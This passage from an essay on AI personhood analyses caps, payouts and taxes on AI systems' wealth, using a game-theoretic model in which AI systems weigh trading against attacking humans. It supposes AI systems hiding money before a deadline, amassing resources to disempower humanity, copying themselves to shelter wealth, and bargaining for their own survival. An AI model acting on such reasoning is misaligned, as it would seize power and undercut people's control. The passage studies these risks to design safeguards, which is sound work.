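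A time limit seems to threaten this arrangement. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation is stable only if the game has no fixed end. If both sides know which trade will be the last, each does better by attacking at that point than by collecting another payoff of 3. Each can foresee this, so each has a reason to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every trade back to the first.

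But a limit on a fund does not necessarily end the trading, because a system whose savings go to the public after 21 years may be able to start earning again the next day. A rule that took everything on a known date would still give the system a growing reason to hide or spend its money as the date approached. A yearly payout or tax avoids that deadline, which is a good reason to prefer it.

A yearly charge still makes trade less attractive. If it took a third of the system's gains, each trade would be worth 2 instead of 3, and the system would need 2,501 trades to earn more than 5,000. Discounting, which means counting future gains as worth less than present ones, can make any number of trades insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein, who leave it out of their simple model, suggest that it would generally just increase the number required. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than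 the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 even without the charge, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade, or 0.04 per cent with the charge. A system that traded many times a day might easily meet either condition.

Another of their examples gives a rough test for a cap. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent of the original total, and would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. By the same arithmetic, AI systems with a 1 per cent chance of winning could expect 0.8 per cent, so a cap that let them hold 1 per cent would leave them better off than fighting would. If their chances rose to 50 per cent, the same cap would give them a strong reason to fight. A cap is therefore safest while AI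 systems are weak, and becomes riskier if they grow powerful in ways that do not depend on wealth.

Those who fear gradual disempowerment would reply that the game leaves out the outcome they worry about. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose control of the economy without being attacked, because AI systems that earned their money honestly could still outbid them. Trade can make both sides richer, but one side's share of the total can rise only if the other's falls. If people spend their gains from trade and AI systems reinvest theirs, the systems' share grows by the formula above.

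Salib and Goldstein partly answer this by arguing that people may keep earning even if AI systems become better at every job. If chips are the systems' scarcest resource, the systems will have reason to save chips for their most valuable work and pay people, who do not run on chips, to do the rest. Salib and Goldstein admit that this fails if energy is the scarcest resource, because people need energy too. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that people would have an income, not that they would keep their share of wealth or the influence that comes with it.

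They also accept that AI systems could use these rights to amass enough resources to disempower humanity. As a safeguard, they suggest recognising a system's property only while it refrains from using its wealth to become more dangerous to people. This sets no limit on how much a system can hold, so it would not prevent a slow, harmless-looking accumulation. They warn that very heavy taxes could make the rights worthless, but think governments have a reason to hold back. Few governments tax foreign companies that heavily, because they would lose the benefits of trade.

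A moderate limit might make cooperation more stable. Salib and Goldstein describe how a party that expects to become weaker has a reason to attack while it is still strong. They think rights to trade avoid this problem because both sides gain. But if people expected AI systems' share of wealth to grow thousands of times over, they might well cancel those rights early. If a payout or tax kept the share roughly constant, people would have less reason to cancel the rights, and the systems would have more reason to trust the promise of them.

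### What kind of person would be subject to the cap

The legal case for a cap would depend on the kind of personhood an AI system had. Alexander and colleagues use the term "fictional" persons for companies and other persons that the law creates. A legislature that gave AI systems this status could include a cap in the terms, much as it makes private foundations pay out money. If it instead recognised a system as a natural person, it would have to explain why the system faced a cap when human billionaires do not, perhaps by pointing out that humans die.

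Alexander and Simon see company-style rights, which Salib and Goldstein favour, as a tool for economic bargaining. They think a system whose survival is at stake may cooperate reliably only if it has rights that the state cannot withdraw. If they are right, a system might tolerate a limit on its wealth much better than a threat to its existence. A legislature could then exempt enough money to store the system and run it at a basic level, and apply the payout, tax or cap to the rest.

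The exemption would bring back the problem of copies. Alexander and colleagues would consider personhood only for systems that are "suitably individuated", meaning distinct enough to count as separate individuals. If every copy qualified and had its own $1 million exemption, a system could shelter $1 billion by making 999 copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves because large numbers of coordinated copies could destabilise the peace. Any per-system exemption would need the same restriction to work.
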